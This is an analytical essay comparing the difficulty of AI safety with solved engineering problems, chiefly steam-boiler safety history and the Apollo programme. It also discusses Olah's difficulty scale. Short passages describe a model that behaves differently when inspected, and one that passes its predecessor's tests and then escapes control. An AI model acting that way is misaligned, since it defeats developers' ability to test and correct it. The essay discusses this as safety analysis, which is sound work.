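# Solved engineering problems as a guide to how hard AI safety is

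## Judging AI safety by problems already solved

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues the wrong goals. The field is young, and nobody knows how hard its central problems are. People who argue about this often compare them with problems engineers have already faced, such as steam boilers, the Moon landing, nuclear reactors and airliners. The comparison usually implies a forecast. If making AI safe is like making boilers safe, patient work and some decades of inspection should be enough, but if it is more like an open question in pure mathematics, nobody can promise an answer by any date.

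Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, uses the term more narrowly to mean that developers can confidently steer the behaviour of the systems they deploy. Its author expects this to take real effort, and more of it as systems grow more powerful. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses chess to explain why. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's, and developers who train a system more capable than themselves are in the novice's position.

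Tractability is how much progress we can expect from a given amount of work, which is different from the size of the problem. A ten-mile wall is a big job but a tractable one, since twice as many bricklayers will build roughly twice as much wall in a week. Tractability is hard to measure directly for AI safety. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that researchers may succeed or fail in reducing the risk, and it could be hard to know which. If nobody can tell how much last year's work changed the risk, the field's own record is a poor guide to what next year's work will achieve. That is a fair reason to look at other fields, where the outcome is already known.

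### Predicting from similar cases

Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. They can add up the time they expect each job to take, from ripping out the old units to tiling, and get about four weeks. Predicting from the details of the case itself like this is called taking the inside view. Or they can ask ten neighbours who had similar work done. If seven waited more than eight weeks, the couple should probably expect more than eight weeks too, even though they cannot name the delay that will cause it. This is the outside view, which predicts from how similar cases went.

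The ten kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case to predict how it will go. Seven in ten is a base rate, the share of cases in the reference class that had a given outcome.

The main difficulty is choosing the reference class. Suppose the couple renovating their kitchen live in an old house and plan to move a wall. If only two of their neighbours did the same, that is too few for a reliable base rate. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them. This problem is severe for AI safety because nobody has ever had to control a machine with broader abilities than its makers. Every candidate for the class differs from AI in some way that might matter, and the candidates had different outcomes. Boilers and airliners became safe, but people still break into computers every day.

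Anthropic's statement contains both views. It took the outside view when it conceded that almost everyone who ever claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, which puts the base rate for such claims being right close to zero. It then argued from the inside view that AI is an exception, because the computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year and more computation had improved the models predictably. Anthropic claimed no comparable evidence about safety. It said that the behaviour of AI systems was very difficult to predict even in the near future, and that the safety of later systems was harder still to predict. With so little inside-view evidence, an estimate of how hard AI safety is depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

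### Chris Olah's difficulty scale

In the same statement, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic said that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and divided that range into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, techniques that developers already had are largely enough. The company named reinforcement learning from human feedback (people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer) and Constitutional AI (a model does much of the judging, using a written list of principles). In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one. The company attached no probabilities to the three scenarios, but added that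 a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Good results from weaker systems are therefore compatible with all three, though they may still favour the first.

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, turned this uncertainty into a drawing. He posted it in a thread on Twitter in the middle of 2023; the author of *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, writing on 3 July of that year, described the thread as recent. The horizontal axis is difficulty, and it has five marks:

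- trivial
- steam engine
- Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon
- P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check
- impossible

The vertical axis shows probability. Each school of thought has a curve that is high over the difficulties its members find likely and low over the others. Anthropic's curve is broad, in keeping with the March statement.

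How people spread their probability across the scale matters more than their single best guess. Suppose two people both name Apollo as their best guess. One puts 90% of her probability there. The other puts 40% on Apollo, 25% on the steam engine, 25% on P versus NP and 5% on each end of the scale. The second person therefore sees a 30% chance that the problem is beyond what a large, well-funded programme could be relied on to solve, so he has far more reason to want a way of stopping. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, spread his own estimate across the scale, with substantial weight on the hard end.

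The views of specialists, taken together, do not narrow the curve. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. *How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to the *Ten Levels* essay a year later, opens with the admission that there is no consensus. This disagreement matters in practice because the right policy at one end of the scale can be a disaster at the other. If today's training methods suffice, improving them makes products both useful and safe. If they do not, the same work makes models look well behaved without fixing the underlying fault, and it speeds up the arrival of more capable models.

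Olah's scale is informal and only ranks problems by difficulty. It doesn't show whether Apollo is twice as hard as the steam engine or a thousand times as hard. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* tries to be more exact by defining its levels by which technique would be enough. At level 1, a system turns out aligned without special effort. At level 2, human feedback is enough, and at level 3, Constitutional AI is. Levels 4 to 6 need ways of supervising systems that unaided humans cannot follow, first with help from other AI systems and then with tools for inspecting the inside of a model. At level 7, researchers must run experiments on dangerous systems that they can still contain. At level 8, such experiments are useless or unsafe, so theory has to come first. Level 9 requires abandoning current methods of building AI, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

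This scale is also only an ordering, as its author says, and the author guesses that the jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8 are large. It covers only technical alignment. A reckless developer can fail even at level 1, and misuse is a bigger concern the easier alignment is, because a system that faithfully does what people ask will do it for bad people too.

### Two readings of "as hard as the steam engine"

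The claim that alignment is as hard as the steam engine could be about total effort or about the kind of problem. If we replace Olah's five marks with a count of person-years, where a person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, the claim is that alignment will take about as much work as the steam engine took, which implies nothing about the sort of work involved. If the claim is about the kind of problem, it means that people can solve alignment the way they developed the steam engine, by building a version, watching how it fails, and building a better one.

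The labels do not show which reading is right. As a measure of effort, the scale looks out of order near the top. Apollo took the labour of hundreds of thousands of people, whereas P versus NP has occupied a small number of mathematicians, whose combined hours must be a tiny fraction of Apollo's. P versus NP is harder because nobody knows how to turn money and staff into progress on it. So the left half of the scale can be read as a measure of work, but somewhere past Apollo it becomes a measure of tractability.

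A smaller ambiguity is whether the steam engine mark refers to building an engine that runs or one that does not kill people. These were separate achievements, since many engines worked well before their boilers burst. Building a safe engine is the closer match for AI safety.

Some people who never mention Olah's scale still make claims that fit the second reading. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that safety will come from many imperfect layers of protection, each covering some of the holes in the others, rather than from one brilliant idea. If that is correct, AI safety is unlike P versus NP, which a single proof would settle. But solving AI safety could still take ten thousand person-years or ten million.

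The history of steam power shows how much the two readings can differ. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. It filled a vessel with steam and then cooled it, creating a partial vacuum that drew water up from a well. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot finished a steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. It had no brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and he reportedly drove it into a wall. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from the end of 2025, changes one condition of this history. In its version, it is 1765 and you must build the vehicle, but you die if you get it wrong.

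A task that needs little work can still be risky if it allows only one attempt. The vehicle would still take one inventor about four years, which is very little compared with anything else on Olah's scale, but the odds of success would be much lower. If each vehicle has an even chance of working, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), and an inventor who learns from each wreck will do better than that. A single attempt will succeed 50% of the time.

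That single attempt is usually called the first critical try, meaning the first attempt under conditions where nobody can undo a failure. Engineers may have practiced before it, but that practice counts only if it took place under the conditions that later proved fatal. They had seventy years of practice with steam before Cugnot, but none of it involved stopping a moving vehicle.

How much of this applies to AI is disputed, and readers of the essay raised two good objections. One is that Olah's steam engine mark may already rule out a first critical try. On this interpretation, "steam engine" describes a world in which current training and testing methods keep working at every level of AI capability, with time to correct mistakes. If there is a first critical try after all, then alignment was harder than the steam engine, and the example refutes no one. This disagreement is partly about a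 label, but it shows that two people can easily agree on a mark and mean different worlds by it.

The second objection is that AI develops in smaller steps than the one from pumps to vehicles. Developers train many smaller models before each larger one, and the larger one usually has much the same design. A new and fatal fault could appear at the next step, but that doesn't make it likely, particularly when the last several steps brought none. The author replies that nobody can foresee the properties of a system able to out-think them, so methods that work on weaker systems may not carry over. This is a good reason not to be confident that the next step will be safe, but it doesn't show that a fatal fault is likely, since plenty of things that nobody can foresee in detail still go roughly as they went before. For the most favorable case, in which alignment is easy and the methods do carry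 over, the author gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI.

Both sides would concede something if they knew how closely the tests resemble real use. The jump between levels 7 and 8 of the ten-level scale depends on the same question, because researchers can still experiment on the dangerous thing up to level 7 but not from level 8 onward. Engineers in older fields also faced that question and came to very different answers.

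### The cases and what to ask of them

Problems at every mark on the scale can also be either chosen or imposed. A chosen problem is one that people posed, picked or reshaped so that they could solve it. An imposed problem gets its difficulty, deadline or both from nature or circumstance.

Five of the cases below are from engineering: steam boilers, spaceflight (Apollo and uncrewed probes), nuclear reactors, commercial aviation, and computer security. Cancer and smallpox are included for contrast, as problems nobody chose. P versus NP and some provably impossible tasks represent the hard end of the difficulty scale.

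The same questions apply to each solved problem. The first is who set the difficulty, because humanity's good technical record means less if people mostly attempted what they could already see how to do. The second is how much damage failures did, and whether people could survive enough of them to learn. How well did the tests match real use? Did the engineers face an opponent? A defence that holds against steam pressure may be worthless against a burglar who studies the lock, and the reverse is also true. It also matters what theory the engineers had, and whether it came before the machines or long after them. The last question is how long success took, since a method that needs a century of accidents is not much help to a field that may have only a few years.

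## Steam boilers: safety learned from explosions

Most of the danger in a steam engine lay in the boiler, the closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Catastrophic boiler bursts are now extremely rare. According to *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure vessels from Safety in Engineering, designers and operators for many decades made boilers safer by learning from their own and other people's accidents. Boilers are so far a hopeful comparison for AI safety if AI developers can learn from accidents in the same way.

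### Why boilers burst

A boiler bursts when the steam pushes harder than the walls can bear, either because the pressure rises too far or because the walls are too weak. Rust thins the plate over the years, and poor iron or bad riveting makes it weak from the start. Low water is a less obvious danger. The water covering the metal above the fire carries heat away. If the level drops, the exposed metal overheats and softens, and it can give way at a pressure it held earlier. The explosion is violent because a boiler stores so much energy. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, cites an estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds per square inch holds enough energy to throw it three and a half miles into the air.

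Early boilers seldom exploded. Bartrip explains in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch. James Watt, whose patent held back competitors until 1800, opposed higher pressures because of the danger. After it expired, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run, and pressures above 30 pounds soon followed. One of the new boilers blew up at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. A historian quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) calls it "the usual tale": the boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

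A safety valve is a plug that a weight or spring holds shut. When the steam pushes harder, the plug lifts and steam escapes until the pressure falls. This works only if nobody adds to the weight, but owners who wanted more power from an engine had a reason to do so. Bartrip reports that operators quite often put bricks on the valve. One British factory inspector doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and he knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above them. Even if nobody tampers with the valve, a rusted or overheated boiler plate may fail below the pressure at which the valve opens.

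Engineers also fitted lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler grew too hot, but explosions kept increasing. Nancy Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) gives two reasons. Engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler, and they had designed their devices for careful, competent operators, who were scarce. When a boiler burst, people usually blamed the operator or the owner and rarely the designer.

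Leveson concludes that Watt was right about high pressure. The early American record is less clear. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a congressional report which found that low-pressure steamboat boilers had at first injured more people than high-pressure ones. This finding proves little without a count of how many of each kind were running, but it shows how poorly people understood the danger at the time.

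### Experiments in a quarry

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed some 60 people. The US Treasury responded by paying for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the popular explanations for boiler explosions one by one. Their tests included blowing up boilers in a quarry outside the city.

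The team disproved the explanation that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. They also found that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further. This contradicted a second explanation, that the water flashed into vapour and burst the vessel. Finally, they showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

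Mistakes like these could kill people. An engineer who believed that fresh water caused explosions might hesitate to refill a boiler that was running low. The team corrected these mistakes without a finished theory of steam, which came only well after the middle of the century. They were able to do so because they could destroy a real boiler at full pressure with nobody near it.

Few people on the rivers heard the results. Langlois and colleagues write that the report appeared in the Institute's journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies. A decade later Congress was still arguing about why boilers exploded. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new report with long summaries of the experiments, and the government printed 10,000 copies.

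### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year. The act, available on GovInfo, called for "skilled and competent" inspectors with no stake in making boilers. They had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the act gave them no criteria. Their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even honest inspections did not help much, because an inspector can learn little about a boiler's strength by looking at it. The act also made an explosion itself evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

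The second law, in 1852, set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service at public expense. Its inspectors tested every boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Because water hardly compresses, it stores little energy, and a weak boiler leaks or splits in the test instead of exploding. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required stamped iron plate and an adequate water supply. It also required a safety valve in a locked case, so that nobody could weigh the valve down, and let inspectors license engineers.

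Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year and how often boilers exploded. Multiplying their rates by their mileage gives total explosions for the seven years on either side of each law. The totals exclude 1838 and count 1852 as "before", since Congress passed the second law in August of that year.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Travel (billion person-miles) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
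|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–37 | 49 | 453 | 2.4 | 20 | 189 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 5.9 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 11.0 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–59 | 41 | 467 | 18.0 | 2 | 26 |

The first law, in 1838, seems to have halved the rate of explosions, but the rate was already falling, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect once they allowed for that trend. After the 1852 law, however, explosions fell well below the earlier trend. Their projection implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if that trend had continued, and the actual number was 47. The gap narrowed from more than fourfold in 1853 to less than twofold in 1860, because the projected rate kept falling too.

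Some of the credit given to the 1852 law may belong to engineering changes. Older feed pumps ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell at every landing, which helps explain why most explosions happened at or near a dock. Around 1850 many owners fitted a separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", that kept the boilers full while the boat stood still. Clear glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads spread at about the same time. A statistical test that looks for a break in 1852 can't fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the law.

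The death figures are unreliable. For 1816 to 1848, the Commissioner of Patents counted 2,562 deaths from steamboat explosions, while a later historian estimated 3,270. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the second law, but the series behind the table gives only 238 on the western rivers for all of 1852. Deaths on boats elsewhere might account for some of the difference. The figures for 1860 are closer, with 125 deaths across the country reported by Scientific American and 111 on the western rivers in the series.

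The series also ends before the worst explosion. In 1865, thirteen years after Congress tried to fix the problem, the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. Design World attributes the explosion to low water in the boilers, made worse by the swaying of the overloaded boat.

### Factories, insurers and the boiler code

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land, and Britain's Parliament had likewise legislated on trains and passenger ships but not on factory boilers. Bartrip gives 104 recorded explosions on land in the 1840s, with 209 deaths; 248 in the 1850s, with 486 deaths; and 483 in the 1860s, with 710 deaths. Recording improved over those decades and the number of boilers grew, so the risk from each boiler may have risen much less than the totals. Still, Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines.

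The engineer William Fairbairn proposed regular boiler inspections in 1851, and in 1855 he founded an association in Manchester to provide them. He invited 635 steam users and 271 joined, paying an entry fee of £2 and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The inspectors could only advise. Fairbairn openly said he also wanted to remove any excuse for government inspection.

From 1859, rival companies offered insurance along with inspection. They lost money if a boiler they had passed blew up, so they had a reason to inspect well. The association argued that insurance would make owners careless, but it was losing business and in 1864 offered a guarantee of its own. The insurers' incentive was often weak, because many owners bought only a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection. With so little at risk, some insurers did not inspect the boilers.

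Members of Parliament introduced bills for compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870, but both failed. A select committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. The select committee's chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Parliament finally passed a Boiler Explosions Act in 1882. Until the 1880s, the only official inquiry into an explosion was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if someone had died and often relied on jurors who knew nothing about boilers.

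British boilers nevertheless became much safer. Explosions killed about 71 people a year in the 1860s and 14 in 1905. Leveson credits the enforcement of high standards late in the century. Bartrip emphasises that the state never set up regular inspection of land boilers, so any enforcement must have come largely from private inspectors and insurers. Better iron and steel probably also helped, but the records don't show how much each contributed.

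Boiler explosions killed far more people in the United States than in Britain. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, as Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881. Woodworking mills had the most explosions. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, a 27-fold gap, though the American population was only about twice as large. The *Steam* handbook notes that many explosions went unrecorded, so the true gap may have been wider.

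Uniform American rules came in the 1910s with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Where two plates overlapped in a riveted seam, cracks could grow slowly out of sight. Striking the boiler with a hammer does not reliably reveal them, according to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, which gives these cracks as the reason for one of the code's prohibitions. Banning a design is sensible when it produces a fault that nobody can find reliably.

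Nobody seems to have measured the code's own effect the way Langlois and colleagues measured the steamboat law's. Deaths became rare in the following decades, but inspection, welding and materials were also improving, and many users were replacing steam engines with electric motors.

### Remedies that went unused

Engineering steadily lowered the risk of steamboat travel from the 1820s, before any law had a measurable effect. Theory helped mainly by ruling out false explanations of explosions. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government-funded research may have saved more lives than regulation did, but their own statistics give this little support. They tested for a break in the trend in 1850, just after 10,000 copies of the findings came out, and found nothing significant. Knowledge may have spread too gradually to produce a break, so the question remains open. The law helped mainly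 by making reluctant owners adopt existing remedies, and insurers did some of the same in factories.

Boiler regulation came slowly. In 1817 a committee of Parliament recommended boiler inspection on passenger steamships, but nothing came of it. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that at about the same time, Philadelphia asked a panel of experts for advice and passed it on to the state legislature, which ignored it. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but each law applied only to travel within one state. In 1832 Congress failed to pass a bill requiring an adequate water supply while a boat was stopped, and it did not require one until 1852. A national code for factory boilers came about sixty years after the 1852 law.

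Part of the reason was that nobody agreed on what caused explosions. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) also cites opposition from steamboat owners and serious doubts about whether Congress had the power to interfere with private property. The risk may also have seemed normal. From 1846 to 1852, boiler explosions killed about 100 people per billion person-miles on the western rivers. American cars killed about 105 per billion vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s, and few people stopped driving. The measures differ slightly, but they are close enough to suggest that people will accept considerable danger from a useful machine.

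Regulators could also choose badly. After the 1852 law, the Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard, and working engineers rebelled against it. In *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote about boilers because she thought software engineers were repeating the history of boiler making. Engines had improved faster than boilers, and computer hardware was improving faster than anyone's ability to write reliable programs for it. Companies were using software to control dangerous machinery anyway.

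Her first remedy was to keep systems simple. A Canadian utility had licensed a computerised emergency shutdown system for a nuclear power station. It had about 6,000 lines of plain code, which engineers could check thoroughly. An equivalent British system had 100,000 lines and hundreds of microprocessors, and it mixed the shutdown functions with ordinary control. She thought even the best checking methods could not handle the British system.

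She also wanted engineers to keep physical safeguards as a backup to the software. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software to do the same job. After seven massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, they added hardware safeguards.

Leveson complained more broadly that software engineers kept inventing new tools without testing whether the old ones worked. She wanted experiments like those of the Franklin Institute, because safety devices based on a wrong theory will not work as well as expected. Her model was Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high-voltage current was too dangerous as it stood, so he developed safety devices for it. She did not want to hold computers back as Watt had tried to hold back high-pressure steam.

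Much of this applies to AI. AI models' abilities have grown faster than anyone's understanding of how they fail. A company under pressure to release a product has the same motive to weaken a safeguard as a mill owner who wanted more steam. Plans that rely on users being careful will fail for the same reason safety valves did.

The remedies fit AI less well. Nobody can keep a large language model to 6,000 lines of plain code, because training sets billions of numbers inside it that no person wrote or can simply read. AI also has no good equivalent of the water test. A boiler inspector knew that pressure mattered and could safely raise it well above the working level. Nobody knows the matching quantity for an AI system, and a test of dangerous abilities may itself be dangerous. Unlike a boiler, a capable AI model may also behave differently when an inspector is watching.

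In 1992 Leveson warned that even a few accidents might be disastrous in systems that could cause large-scale destruction. Twelve years later she returned to boilers in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and argued that learning from accidents was no longer enough, and that engineers also had to put more effort into preventing the first one.

### If the first explosion is the last

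The essay about a steam vehicle in 1765, whose builder dies if he forgets the brakes, presents an extreme case of this worry. It describes two ways an alignment problem no harder than the steam engine could still kill everyone. In one, developers align a model that is not quite powerful enough to be dangerous and then build a much more powerful one. Their methods fail on the new model in ways that a little tinkering would fix, but the model is clever enough to pass the tests that caught problems in its predecessor, and it escapes before anyone can fix the methods.

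Boiler history includes a similar step. Owners with decades of experience at 10 pounds per square inch had learned little about how the same kind of boiler would behave at 30. That counts against the reply that AI develops too gradually for such surprises, since the rise in pressure also looked gradual from year to year. Still, Watt foresaw the danger, which suggests that a new fault need not be unforeseeable. High-pressure boilers also failed one at a time, and plenty of people survived to study the wreckage.

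The other reply was that "steam engine" on Olah's scale already means a problem that allows repeated attempts. The history supports that reading. The western rivers alone had 103 explosions in the eight years up to 1852, and engineers and legislators needed failures on that scale to get as far as they did. On that reading, anyone who places AI at the steam engine mark is claiming that the failures will be survivable as well as that the work is manageable, and the claim about survivability needs its own evidence.

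If smaller AI models fail for the same reasons as larger ones, developers may still be able to provoke failures on purpose, as Bache's team did, where they do little harm, and learn from them before the dangerous attempt. One reader of the essay was more hopeful, and suggested that an imperfectly aligned model might want to improve and so help its developers find its faults. That would be a great advantage that boiler engineers didn't have. However, the developers would have to know that the model was sincere, which is much of what they were trying to find out.

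In the essay's second story, the developers know how to align a powerful system but skip the work because it takes time and they fear a competitor will finish first. Neither reply answers this, because gradual progress and repeated attempts help people find a remedy but don't make anyone use it. Of the essay's stories, this one has the most support from boiler history, since owners and legislators left known remedies unused for decades while the explosions continued.

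## Apollo and space probes: a chosen goal that had to work the first time

Boiler makers had thousands of boilers in service and could learn from each one that burst. NASA launched its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, only 13 times, so it could not count on learning much from failed launches. But unlike the boiler makers, its engineers could calculate beforehand how big a rocket they needed, and they were working toward a goal that President Kennedy had picked partly because his advisers thought the United States could reach it.

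### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards. It has to carry its own fuel, so much of the early fuel goes on moving the later fuel. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the formula for this in 1903:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass with full tanks and m₁ is the mass with empty ones. We can rearrange the formula to find the starting mass for a trip: m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ), where e is about 2.72. Each extra kilometre per second multiplies the starting mass by the same factor.

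By Newton's laws, a spacecraft in low Earth orbit needs a speed change of about 3.1 km/s to reach the Moon and another 2.9 km/s to brake and land, or 6.0 km/s in total. Ordinary rocket fuels of the time produced exhaust at roughly 3 km/s. Because the total is about twice the exhaust speed, the spacecraft's mass in Earth orbit must be about e², or 7.4, times its mass on landing. A spacecraft weighing 14,000 pounds in orbit would therefore put about 1,900 pounds on the Moon.

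The Soviet Union had a rocket of exactly that size in 1961. Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's rocket centre, estimated in a letter of 29 April, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), that it could land a payload of about 1,400 pounds. That leaves about 500 of our 1,900 pounds for empty tanks and engines.

Bringing a person home is much harder. Leaving the Moon for the Earth takes about 2.8 km/s more, which raises the total to 8.8 km/s and the ratio to about 19. The one-person Mercury capsule weighed 3,900 pounds. Returning it from the Moon would take over 70,000 pounds in Earth orbit, five times what the Soviet rocket could lift, even if the tanks and engines weighed nothing. Real tanks and a bigger capsule would add to that, so von Braun's figure of a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet one looks about right.

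Engineers could see from the same formula where to save weight. Burning hydrogen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.2 km/s, which would cut the ratio from 19 to 8. They could also leave the capsule circling the Moon and send down only a light lander, so that the fuel for the journey home never had to land and take off again. NASA (1961) had written down vehicle weights and rocket requirements for the lander plan by the end of October, less than six months after Kennedy announced the goal.

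Engineers could use this to work out what the rocket had to do and to reject hopeless plans before spending money on them, though it didn't prove that anyone could build the rocket. AI developers have no formula for calculating, from a model's design and training, the chance that it will behave well when nobody can check.

### A race the United States could win

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Eight days later Kennedy asked in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) whether any space programme promised dramatic results "in which we could win". Von Braun and Hugh Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, rated the options by the chance of beating the Soviets.

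| Goal | Dryden | Von Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | No chance | No good chance |
| Soft landing of instruments on the Moon | The Soviets could do it now | Sporting chance |
| Crew around the Moon | A chance, by 1966 | Sporting chance, 1965–66 |
| Crew on the Moon and back | A chance, in 1967 | Excellent chance, 1967–68 |

Von Braun thought the United States had its best chance of beating the Soviets at the most difficult goal, landing a crew on the Moon and bringing them home. The Soviets were ahead because they had a bigger rocket, but it was far too small for that. Both countries would have to start almost from scratch, and American industry was stronger. For an easier goal, the Soviets could have used the rocket they already had.

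The goal also had to be within reach. The space historian John Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo* that a NASA working group under George Low had reported in February that "no invention or breakthrough" was needed to make a safe crewed flight to the Moon feasible. Kennedy later told an audience at Rice University that Americans had chosen the Moon because it was hard, but in private he had asked for something hard that they could win. In November 1962 he told NASA's head, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that beating the Soviets was the only justification for spending so much so fast.

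Many of the people who had to get a crew to the Moon did not think it would be easy, although MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012) calls the trip easy because the Moon is only three days away. When Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961, the United States had put one man in space, for 15 minutes. Robert Gilruth, who led the spacecraft engineers, was unprepared for the announcement, and NASA was not sure how to land a crew at all, let alone by 1970. Its managers had requested a feasibility study, *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, only on 2 May. Low's group could see that the physics allowed the trip and that known kinds of engine would do, but nobody could calculate in the same way whether a few hundred thousand people would finish the job on time.

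Kennedy's advisers screened Apollo for feasibility, so it is not a typical hard problem. They rejected goals that the United States would probably not reach first, and they would have been very unlikely to recommend one that needed unknown physics. A problem that passes such screening is more likely to be solvable than one that nobody chose. Nobody has screened AI safety in this way. Its problems arise from increasingly capable systems that companies are building because the systems look useful and profitable.

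### What it cost

Early cost estimates varied widely. Low's group thought a landing programme would cost $7 billion. A few weeks earlier, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers had put the figure at $34 billion to $46 billion, and Eisenhower had replied that he was "not about to hock his jewels". The programme actually cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to figures from NASA's budget documents in Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). That was nearly four times the estimate from Low's group, even though the group had been right about the engineering.

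Other published totals differ mainly in what they include. Casey Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, counts $20.6 billion for research and development alone. In *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, The Planetary Society, where Dreier works, puts the whole lunar effort at $28 billion, or $288 billion in 2019 money. That total includes the robotic scouts and the Gemini flights, which rehearsed some of the techniques in Earth orbit.

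At the end of 1965 NASA had 34,300 staff and 376,700 contract workers, about 411,000 people in all, most of whom worked on Apollo. The contractor workforce had been 36,500 in 1960, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

More money did speed up much of this work. Von Braun wrote in his letter that his centre worked a single shift of about 46 hours a week, and that a second shift would greatly help in critical areas. He advised against a third because tired engineers make mistakes. By the autumn of 1962 NASA was aiming for a landing in late 1967, and Webb told Kennedy that only a high-risk crash programme could bring it forward to late 1966. Extra money could therefore save about a year, even in a programme with nearly unlimited political support. The landing came in July 1969, eight years and two months after Kennedy's speech.

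More money may not help AI safety as much as it helped Apollo. NASA could hire people to design a valve or test an engine because it knew it needed valves and engines. Safety researchers still disagree about which pieces of work would add up to a solution.

### Testing towards the landing

The F-1, the engine of the Saturn V's first stage, suffered from violent pressure waves that could destroy it within a fraction of a second. No theory could predict which designs would be stable, so engineers tested them on the ground first. They set off small bombs inside running engines to start the waves, and changed the design until the waves died away by themselves. The Franklin Institute had taken a similar approach to boilers. Apollo had the rocket equation, but it relied on trial and error for some of its worst problems. This worked because an engine bolted to a stand burns much as it does in flight.

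Testing whole rockets was slower. Von Braun's team preferred to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top and then add working stages one at a time, so that if a flight failed, the newest part was the likely cause. In September 1963 two veteran engineers told George Mueller, the new head of crewed spaceflight, that a landing before 1970 was unlikely at an acceptable risk. They expected the first attempt in late 1971. Mueller responded by ordering "all-up" tests, in which the rocket flew with all working stages from the first flight. He gave up some of the information gained by adding stages one at a time to save time.

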